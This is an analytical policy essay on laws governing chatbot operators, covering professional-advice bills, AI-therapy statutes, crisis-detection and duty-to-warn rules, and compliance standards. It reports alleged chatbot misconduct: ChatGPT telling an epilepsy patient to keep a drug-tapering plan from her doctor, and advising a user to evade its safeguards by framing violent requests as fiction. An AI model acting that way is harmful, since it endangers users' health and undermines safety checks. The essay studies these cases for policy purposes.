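The earliest version, in the Assembly in March 2025, would have barred chatbots from giving "any medical or psychological advice" (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025). The next month's version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), barred "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime of unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered medicine, pharmacy, nursing, psychology, engineering and several other professions, with a parallel rule for law.

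The word "substantive" attracted the most attention, but the reference to unlicensed practice limited its scope. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease or other physical condition. A chatbot could probably still have said that a medicine often causes dizziness, but probably not "You have an inner-ear infection, so halve your dose." Many useful answers fall between those two. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted that courts would struggle with both "substantive" and "practice", since existing cases on unlicensed practice concern people.

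The bill put liability on the operator, which it called the "proprietor", and not on developers that only license their technology. If a pharmacy chain put a chatbot on its website using a model from OpenAI, the chain would be liable. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT, because it runs that service itself. Perkins Coie warns that it will be harder to tell operators from developers when several companies adapt and host one product.

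The proposed New York bill would not let a proprietor escape liability merely by telling users that its chatbot was not human. Similarly, under licensing law, a person who performs surgery without a licence can't defend himself by pointing to a sign that says he isn't a surgeon. Under the bill, users could sue for actual damages, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, thought the bill might increase litigation more than it reduced unlicensed practice.

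In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), its committee on AI backed the bill but had "significant concerns" about putting so many professions into one statute. The committee feared uncertain enforcement and a chilling effect on legitimate uses, and recommended starting with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

On 26 May 2026 the Senate replaced the core of the bill. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), an operator may not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious member of a covered profession in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The amendment removed the ban on substantive advice and users' right to sue. The attorney general would enforce the law instead, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies that only license the technology would remain exempt,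 and a notice that the chatbot is not human would still give no protection. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

The new wording addresses a different problem, impersonation. A chatbot that calls itself Dr Emma and claims to have a medical degree may be impersonating a doctor, but one that truthfully describes itself as an AI and then tells a patient how to stop a medicine probably isn't, however dangerous the instructions. The word "knowingly" narrows the bill further. The bill deems operators to know that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, but not to know what the chatbot claimed in a given conversation, so an operator could argue that it did not know about Dr Emma's claims. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-B* (2025) omitted both "knowingly" and the exception for users who evade safeguards.

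Neither version became law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent its bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the session ended, while the Assembly's version had reached third reading. According to the New York State Academy of Family Physicians' *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026), bills that had not passed both houses died and must start again under new numbers, because 2026 was the second year of a two-year cycle.

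### Laws on AI therapy and false credentials

Several other states have legislated for a single field, as the bar association's committee recommended. Dechert, a law firm, contrasts S7263's reach across professions with narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. These laws, with others in Utah and California, differ mainly in whether they restrict what a chatbot does or what it claims to be:

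| Law | Main rule | Does honesty about being an AI satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | Nobody may provide therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | No |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that it can | No |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots may operate, with disclosures and limits on advertising and the sale of users' data | Partly |
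| Tennessee, SB 1580 (2026) | Companies may not present AI as a qualified mental health professional | Largely |
| California, AB 489 (2025) | AI may not use titles or wording that imply a healthcare licence | Largely |

Rules about claimed credentials are much easier to apply than rules about the quality of advice. An inspector can search transcripts for "I'm a licensed therapist", and an operator can filter the phrase. These rules prevent a real harm, because a false credential gives the user a reason to trust the advice. But they don't cover bad advice from a system that makes no false claims.

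Bans on the activity have the opposite weakness, because it is hard to say which conversations count as therapy. A chatbot that nobody sells as therapy may respond to a user's account of a divorce with much the same sympathy and suggestions as a therapist. Soon after the Illinois law passed, Tech Policy Press pointed out that it was unclear whether the ban covered a company like Meta, or only businesses that use chatbots to offer therapy. The same doubt applies to Nevada's law, which refers to how a system is programmed. If these laws cover only products marketed as therapy, they may push users from specialised services, which can hire clinicians, towards general ones.

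Plaintiffs have begun to use licensing rules in private lawsuits, even where no statute deals with AI. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that plaintiffs in one case claimed OpenAI had competed unfairly by offering a product that in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The firm called the theories in such cases untested. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from another case, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a man named Scott with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, wrote him a recovery plan and convinced him that he didn't need a doctor.

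### The lawsuit over an epilepsy medicine

A case filed in a California state court on 27 October 2026 closely resembles the example of the dizzy patient. All of the family's statements about ChatGPT's role are allegations.

Bowen Wan, who lived in Seattle, had epilepsy and had taken the anti-seizure medicine lamotrigine for several years. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), she learned her job was ending and feared problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. The chatbot allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint describes a reduction from 400 milligrams a day to zero.

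Wan had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell. ChatGPT allegedly told her these were part of recovery and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents claim the dose reduction contributed to her death. They also allege that ChatGPT was "effectively practicing medicine without a license", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

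The parents will have to prove causation, which may be difficult because sudden death also occurs in people with epilepsy who take their medicine, although uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. The schedule may not be decisive either. The drug's American label recommends reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks, so 25 days is not obviously reckless. But that recommendation is meant for patients whose doctor has decided they should stop and is monitoring them. If the allegations are true, the more serious failures were that nobody with medical training decided she should stop, and that the plan continued after she reported seizures.

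The case also shows how a duty to refer can be too weak. According to chat logs reported by *The New York Times* and summarised by WPXI, Wan raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. The operator could have complied with a statute that required one referral per user. A better duty would require a new referral whenever the user reports a new or worse symptom, and would forbid the chatbot to contradict the referral, for example by suggesting that she keep the plan from her doctor.

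The licensing laws would treat the same facts differently. New York's original bill would probably have covered the alleged schedule because it would count as individual treatment advice. The amended bill would cover it only if the chatbot had also posed as a doctor. The therapy laws don't cover epilepsy.

### How good the answers are

The case for a ban depends partly on how often chatbots give people bad medical advice. Models' scores on medical exams don't predict this well, because patients describe their problems less clearly than exam questions do.

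In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared how well chatbots assess medical scenarios on their own with how well people do when using them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always take up the chatbot's correct suggestions.

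The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so they did not feel the pain they described. But a user may still fail to mention the warfarin to a better model. In the experiment with synthetic patients described earlier, follow-up questions greatly improved diagnoses, which also suggests that missing facts cause much of the trouble.

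AI companies have dropped many of their medical warnings. Tech Policy Press cites a study in which models from 2025 included a warning in fewer than 1% of their answers to medical questions. Restoring a standard line that the chatbot is not a doctor would probably achieve little, since it isn't specific to the user's case.

### Asking and referring, or a ban

Banning chatbots from giving individual treatment advice means nobody has to decide whether the advice was good. It also protects users who would skip the questions or ignore a referral. But the evidence does not suggest that most answers are dangerous, and a refusal hurts somebody who can't get or pay for an appointment more than somebody with a doctor. The strength of this objection depends on where people go when a chatbot refuses. A ban may save lives if they see a doctor, but it may lead to deaths if they turn to strangers on a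 forum. Nobody seems to have measured where they go. A broad ban might also lead companies to withdraw health features that work well.

A duty to ask and refer targets the failure the studies found, and a transcript will usually show whether the operator complied. It offers less protection when a chatbot asks every question and then gives a wrong answer. Users can also learn to ignore advice to see a doctor if it appears at the end of every reply about a sore throat. The duty should therefore apply only to defined situations, such as a request to start, stop or change a medicine, or a symptom that may be an emergency.

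The two approaches can work together if the ban is narrow. A statute could forbid chatbots from writing a dosing schedule for stopping certain prescribed medicines, including anti-seizure drugs, without a clinician's approval. For other questions about the user's own treatment, the chatbot would have to ask about illnesses and medicines, state the main risks, and say whom to see and how soon. Neither rule would apply to general information. Under such a statute, ChatGPT could have told Wan that memory and speech problems are worth raising with her neurologist, who might be able to change the drug or the dose, and helped her write down what to say at the appointment.

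## Duties when a user is in crisis or threatens others

A chatbot that sends a patient back to her neurologist leaves the decision to her. If a user writes that he will kill himself tonight, or that he plans to shoot a classmate, legislators may want the company to do more, including things the user would refuse. From the least to the most intrusive response, the company could:

1. refer the user to a crisis line,
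2. interrupt the conversation,
3. have an employee read it,
4. notify a parent, or
5. notify the police.

The more intrusive the response, the more harm it does if the company has misread the user. A novelist who sees a hotline number after drafting a suicide scene loses a few seconds. If the police come to her door, she loses her privacy, and such visits occasionally end in injury.

### Referral and notice to a parent

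Under California's SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must cover adults as well as children.

SB 1119 adds duties towards children from 1 July 2027. Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family sued OpenAI. Under the text in GovBuddy, the operator needs a documented protocol that gives a child timely support within the service and a clear referral. A stronger duty begins if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that the child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

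- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, or
- give the child streamlined access to a crisis helpline, such as a button that calls 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

Since either is enough, an operator can comply by offering the button and never contacting a parent. *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release on the bill, overstates the duty by listing notifying a parent of a credible threat as a requirement. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then also preserve the relevant records.

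The choice between the two responses has some justification. Some children are in crisis because of a parent, and the operator will rarely know which ones, so the exception for serious harm requires it to guess. Other children have no linked account. The operator must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent, and tell them again when it does. This is fair to the children, but they may confide less as a result.

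The duty has two further limits. It begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists, and the statute does not expressly require the operator to look for one, so a company that detects threats poorly would seldom have to do more than make the referral. The duty also covers only harm to the child. If a 15-year-old describes a plan to attack his school, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging him, but it does not have to tell anyone about the plan.

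### California's failed bill to pause conversations

AB 1988 would have required the second and third responses, for adults too, and would have covered threats to others. As introduced by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin on 13 February 2026, the bill would have required a chatbot to stop replying for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a "credible crisis expression" after a first supportive message. Under the amended version of 14 April, a person rather than a timer would have decided when the conversation could resume. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows both versions.

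A credible crisis expression was a statement that reasonably indicated an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator had to judge this from context and could not rely on keywords alone. The amended bill then required the following steps:

1. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user that a second one within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. It would also acknowledge the user's distress, encourage the user to seek human support and display the contact details for 988.
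2. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop conversing and again display those details.
3. A human moderator working for the operator would read the statements in context, decide what to do and document the reasons.

The moderator would follow the operator's published policy, which could provide for ending the pause, suspending the account, or notifying the user's contacts or the authorities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) explains that the bill required only that a person take "a hard look" at the conversation and did not dictate the outcome.

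The bill's findings stated that a pause can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsive action. Some evidence supports acting within minutes. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of suicide in that episode no more than ten minutes before the attempt. Chatbots' safeguards can also weaken in long exchanges, and a pause could stop a conversation that has gone wrong.

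But the same finding is a reason to worry about how the pause would end. AB 1988 set no deadline for the moderator, so a user who wrote at 3 am might have waited hours with only a list of phone numbers. Users would also have learned from the first warning that repeating a suicidal thought ends the conversation. Some would have called 988, but others would probably have hidden the thought or opened a different app.

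CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, opposed the bill unless amended. It argued that human review would expose users' sensitive conversations, that the definition would cover speech that did not indicate a crisis, and that fixed wording would prevent companies from following newer clinical advice. The state board that licenses therapists supported the bill but recommended that it require training for the moderators. The lack of this requirement was an important omission because the bill left so much to the moderators' judgement.

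AB 1988 passed the Assembly, but the Senate's privacy committee never heard it because Pellerin had three scheduled hearings cancelled in June. *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a 23 July memo to the licensing board, reported that the bill had died in that committee.

### How often an alert is right

All of these duties depend on telling a real crisis from a song lyric, a joke or a scene in a novel. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations and 0.15% of them show a real crisis. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

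| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are correct, or about 12%. The detector is fairly accurate, but conversations without a crisis outnumber those with one by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of conversations without a crisis.

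The assumed 0.15% seems realistic, and perhaps too high, given OpenAI's figures. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is the basis for the roughly 560,000 people cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

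Those figures are shares of users, and one user may have dozens of conversations in a week. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in only about 0.05% of messages. If a statute required the same detector to judge each message separately, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Whether a duty applies to each user or each message therefore affects the number of false alarms as well as what counts as a breach.

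Detectors have done much better than this in a narrower setting. Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*, tested one on 102,471 messages sent to an American telehealth provider. It caught 98% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its alerts were right. Specialists typically saw flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with nine hours before the provider introduced the system. However, people seldom send a healthcare provider short stories or song lyrics, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on a general-purpose chatbot.

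OpenAI also reports that, in its tests, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The tests covered only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show how many crises the company's detectors miss or how many of their alerts are wrong.

Predicting a suicide attempt, which is closer to what SB 1119's "credible and imminent threat" requires, is also much harder than recognising that someone has expressed a suicidal thought. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models, most of them based on health records. For most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high-risk later died by suicide. A chatbot company has the advantage of seeing what the person is writing at that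 moment, but it usually lacks their medical history.

### Which responses the error rate allows

A referral is easy to defend when 12% of flagged users may need it. The company shows a crisis line to 1,350 people who may need it and 9,985 who do not. An operator could reasonably make the detector more sensitive to reach some of the 150 people it missed, accepting more false alarms. The main limit is that users may stop noticing a message that appears too often.

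An automatic pause after a single alert is harder to justify, because it would cut off nearly 10,000 people without cause. AB 1988's requirement of a second statement would have helped, though it is hard to say how much. If the detector's two judgements were independent, it would flag 1,215 of the real cases twice and only about 100 of the others, so about 92% of pauses would be justified. But the judgements are not independent, because a detector that mistakes a novelist's dialogue for a threat will probably make the same mistake on the next page. Some people in a crisis will also not repeat the statement.

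Human review improves the later decisions, but it takes time and reduces privacy. If reading each flagged conversation takes ten minutes, the 11,335 alerts require about 1,890 hours of work, and employees read almost 10,000 private conversations that contained no crisis. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would pass on 1,215 real cases and about 500 mistaken ones, so about 71% of the confirmed cases would be real. That may be accurate enough for notifying the parent of a child in immediate danger, if the parent is not the source of the danger. It is much more doubtful that it is accurate enough for sending the police to an adult's home, since about three in ten visits would be mistakes.

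Threats against others are probably much rarer than suicidal thoughts. If one conversation in 100,000 revealed a real plan for an attack, the same detector would find nine of the ten plans in a million conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even after equally accurate human review, fewer than 2% of the cases sent to the police would be real. A duty to report every alert is therefore indefensible, and a duty to report every case that a reviewer thinks might be serious is not much better. A useful reporting duty would need to depend on details that harmless conversations rarely contain, such as a named target together with a weapon or a date.

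OpenAI's practice has partly reflected this difference. In August 2025 it said it sent conversations about planned violence against others to human reviewers, and might tell the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The law has faced a similar problem with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

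People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court found an exception in the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a foreseeable victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might do this by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

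California later specified that a therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that have neither rule.

Lior proposes a narrow version of the duty for AI companies. These companies sometimes have special knowledge of a danger, as Poddar's psychologist did, and their automated systems already flag dangerous conversations. They also owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a warning would conflict with fewer legal obligations. Lior thinks this approach would also help claimants, because a court could decide whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew without deciding the harder question of whether a chatbot is a defective product.

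The point about confidentiality only removes an obstacle to a warning. It does not establish the special relationship on which *Tarasoff* rests. A therapist accepts a patient, examines him and applies professional training, whereas a company may have hundreds of millions of users whom no employee has ever met. The analogy to a therapist is strongest once a trained employee has read a user's conversations and judged the danger, because somebody at the company then knows about a particular person.

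Lior acknowledges other difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly. Tarasoff was an identifiable victim, but many users who write about violence name nobody, so the company may not know whom to warn. A broad duty could also lead companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a threat. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, but a statute could deal with it more reliably by requiring a basic level of monitoring, as AB 1988 did.

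Lior cites a lawsuit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, whose account Google's systems allegedly flagged 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If this is true, the company had many warnings and did nothing effective about them. But a court deciding whether Google was careless would also need to know how many other accounts had 38 flags, and how many of their owners were in danger. That many flags may be common, and may look like a clear warning only in hindsight.

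### Whether duties to warn reduce killings

The best-known study of the duty's effects, *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by the economist Griffin Edwards, found that the duty may do harm. Edwards estimated that laws requiring a warning increased homicides by 5%. Because American states adopted different duty-to-warn laws at different times, he could use a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares how a state's homicide rate changed after it adopted a law with how rates changed over the same years in states that had not.

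The proposed explanation is that some dangerous patients will avoid treatment or keep quiet if they know that a therapist must report threats, and the therapist will lose the chance to calm them. Therapists may also avoid taking on patients who seem violent.

The result deserves caution because states did not adopt these laws at random, and homicide rates changed for many other reasons in the 1980s and 1990s, including the crack cocaine trade, which affected some states earlier and more severely than others. The model controls for permanent differences between states and changes common to all of them, but not for every local trend. Edwards also studied total homicides, so he could not tell whether the additional killers were people who had avoided therapy. An increase of 5% seems large for that explanation, because researchers usually attribute only about 4% of violence in the United States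 to serious mental illness. The study is better evidence that such laws can increase homicides than of the size of the increase.

Therapy can make a person less violent, but nobody has shown that talking to a general-purpose chatbot does, so driving a dangerous user away from a chatbot may do less harm than driving a patient away from therapy. It may even help if the chatbot has been encouraging him. But a user can also leave more easily, because he can download an open-weight model and run it on a computer that no company monitors, while a patient who distrusts his therapist has to find another. Users who are distressed but not dangerous, who far outnumber those who kill, may also stop confiding in a service that can report them.

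### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged messages that included scenarios of gun violence. Employees debated what to do. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, some thought the messages indicated potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police.

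OpenAI did not contact the police until after the killings. According to the news site paNOW, the company said the activity had not met its threshold because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. After the shooting, it discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened another account. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her to evade its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction.

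The company's main mistakes came after its system had flagged the account and people had read the messages. By then it had already dealt with the many false alarms that make automatic reporting indefensible. It banned the user, which penalised her but didn't inform anyone who could have helped her or protected others, and the ban didn't keep her off the service.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, uses the case to argue against compulsory reporting. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental-health crises and the firearms in her home, while OpenAI had only the text of her chats. Companies with so little context would report when in doubt, and the police would have to investigate many ambiguous messages.

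That is a strong objection to a broad duty. But in a case that several employees found alarming, the fact that the company and the police knew different things favours a report. Messages that seemed ambiguous to OpenAI might have worried an officer who knew about the guns. OpenAI could not connect the messages to the guns, and neither could the police, who had never seen the messages.

### Canada's response

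No clear legal framework had required OpenAI to report what it found. Two weeks after the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's senior leaders. He said Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who researches cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thought a law on notifying the police was possible but said reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

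The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), the bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies behind AI chatbots, which would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These are system-level duties, and their strength will depend on the details regulators set. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, made this point when he called the bill a good first step (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

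The bill does not require companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for this requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission the day after the bill appeared, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Code needed no change, and expected the duties in C-34 to make such cases easier to argue in court.

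C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), so legislators could add a reporting duty. They could model it partly on the US law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report apparent cases they know about but does not require them to search for any. Intentions are much harder to classify than images, so a duty to report threats should begin only after a trained person has read the conversation.

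The hardest choice would be where to set the threshold for reporting. A duty limited to imminent threats would probably not have required a report in June 2025, since the attack was eight months away and OpenAI had applied much the same test. A duty covering any credible threat of serious violence, however distant, might have required one, but it would also lead to more reports to the police about people who were never going to hurt anyone. The legislature would have to decide how many such mistakes to accept.

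## Deciding whether one failed conversation breaks the law

Suppose a statute requires an operator to tell each user that its chatbot is not human, and a software fault hides the notice from one user. Whether the operator has broken the law depends on the standard in the statute. Under a duty of result, the operator is in breach because the notice did not appear, whatever caused the fault. Under a duty of reasonable care, the operator is in breach only if it did less than a careful company would have done. Under a duty to maintain a protocol, the operator needs a working procedure for showing notices, and a single missing notice is weak evidence that it had no such procedure.

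### The three standards in California's statutes

California's companion chatbot laws use all three standards, as the California Legislature's text of SB 243 and the text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy show:

| Standard | Wording | Effect of one failed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | SB 243: the operator "shall issue a clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | It is a breach |
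| Reasonable care | SB 1119: the operator must implement "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of conduct towards children, such as encouraging self-harm | It is evidence that the measures were inadequate |
| Protocol | SB 243: the chatbot may not engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicide and self-harm content | It is weak evidence, unless the operator had no protocol or ignored it |

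The protocol must include crisis referrals, so it is unclear whether one missed referral breaches the duty to maintain it. A user who received no referral could argue that an operator maintains such a protocol only if it makes the referral every time. The operator could reply that it had a protocol, which failed once. The operator's reading fits the word "maintains" better, but it becomes less convincing as failures accumulate, because an operator that routinely ignores its protocol is hardly maintaining it.

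From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This figure will show that a protocol is running but not how often it fails. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals may have missed 100 users who needed one, or 10,000. A legislator could also require an estimate of missed referrals, which operators could produce by having people review a random sample of conversations.

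SB 1119's standard of care applies to the operator's measures, such as training, filters and tests, whereas a malpractice court judges the advice a doctor gave to one patient. If a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to drink, her lawyers must still identify a reasonable measure that the operator failed to take. Their case would be easier if a filter had flagged the same subject in her account a week earlier and the operator had done nothing.

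### From "reasonable measures" to "prevent"

Small changes in wording can alter the standard a duty sets. SB 243 requires operators to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for users they know are minors. A 2026 bill, SB 300, would have shortened this to "prevent". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), operators would then have been liable "regardless of the measures they take".

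Three business groups objected that the bill could make a company liable for a single reply, despite good safeguards and "the probabilistic nature of AI systems". They also argued that it would treat companies that take extensive precautions the same as those that take none. But according to the committee's analysis, if the bill did expose companies to significant liability, that would raise significant questions about whether their products were safe for minors.

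The groups' second argument is overstated, because a careful company would have fewer failures and therefore pay less. Their first argument is stronger, since a company that can't prevent every failure might exclude all minors, including those who would have benefited.

The Senate passed SB 300 unanimously, but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The committee's analysis of SB 1119 describes a June version that required "measures that prevent" the listed conduct. The legislature added "reasonable" before passing that bill.

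Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a bill with a stricter test, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. An operator could have broken that law before any conversation went wrong. It is very hard to show that a language model could never produce a harmful reply, and Newsom feared that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use.

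### What 1,000 failures in a million conversations show

A service that complies with its legal duty in 99.9% of 1,000,000 conversations fails in 1,000 of them. If that duty is a duty of result, the operator has committed 1,000 breaches, but if it is a duty of care, a court would need to know more about the failures to decide whether the operator was at fault.

Judging 1,000 failures in a million conversations first requires knowing how many of those conversations triggered the duty. An opening notice is due in every conversation, so 1,000 missing notices are a failure rate of 0.1%. A crisis referral is due much less often. If 1,500 of the million conversations show a crisis, as in the earlier example, 1,000 missing referrals mean the operator failed to make two-thirds of the referrals it owed. A service that never referred anybody would still comply in 99.85% of all conversations. A statute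 that sets a compliance rate should therefore count only the conversations in which the duty arose.

The failures may also have a common cause. Suppose 5,000 of the million conversations are very long, and 800 of the failures occur in them. The failure rate is then 16% in long conversations and about 0.02% in the rest. Companies know that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a careful operator would have tested them there. Failures scattered across all kinds of users and conversations are more likely to be the ones that remain even when an operator has been careful.

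Timing also matters. A faulty update that hides 1,000 notices in one afternoon, before the operator discovers and withdraws it, is easier to excuse than about three missing notices a day for a year after users have complained.

American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a $20,000 repair would have prevented 900 missing crisis referrals, at about $22 each, an operator that knew this and did nothing would be plainly careless. But if catching the remaining 100 would have required employees to spend ten minutes reading each of the million conversations, a court would probably not expect the operator to do it, because it would have taken about 167,000 hours.

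It also matters which part of the system failed. Ordinary program code can display a label almost every time, whereas a model may fail to follow an instruction to say that it is an AI. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions in a prompt make violations less likely but can't prevent them. An operator that relies on such an instruction when a fixed label would do has little excuse when it fails. A duty of result is therefore reasonable for notices, timers and buttons, which code controls, while reasonable care is usually the fairer standard for the content of the model's replies.

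### The case for judging the whole system

The strongest argument for system-level duties is that an operator can reduce how often its chatbot gives harmful replies but can't guarantee that any particular reply will be safe. Two equally careful companies may cause different amounts of harm by chance. A regulator that examines their testing, staffing and response to known faults can judge what each company controlled, and can order a repair that protects every later user. A lawsuit over one conversation may end in a payment without fixing the fault.

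The UK built its main internet safety law, the *Online Safety Act 2023*, on this idea. The Act requires providers to identify, mitigate and manage risks of harm, and aims for services that are "safe by design". Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, describes the Act's framework as requiring systems and processes that keep users safe from illegal content and protect children from harmful content.

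During the July 2023 debates on the Online Safety Bill, the minister Lord Parkinson said platforms would "not be penalised for making the wrong calls" on individual pieces of illegal content, and that the communications regulator, Ofcom, would instead judge their systems and processes. OSA Network, which quotes him, adds that running a moderation system still means applying rules to individual items, although this is not the Act's primary obligation. The Act requires providers to base those decisions on all the relevant information reasonably available to them, which depends on the provider's size and whether people or software made the decision.

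In practice, Ofcom looks at a company's overall performance. In October 2026, X submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). The Act covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a type of service the Act regulates, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that a new law lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content.

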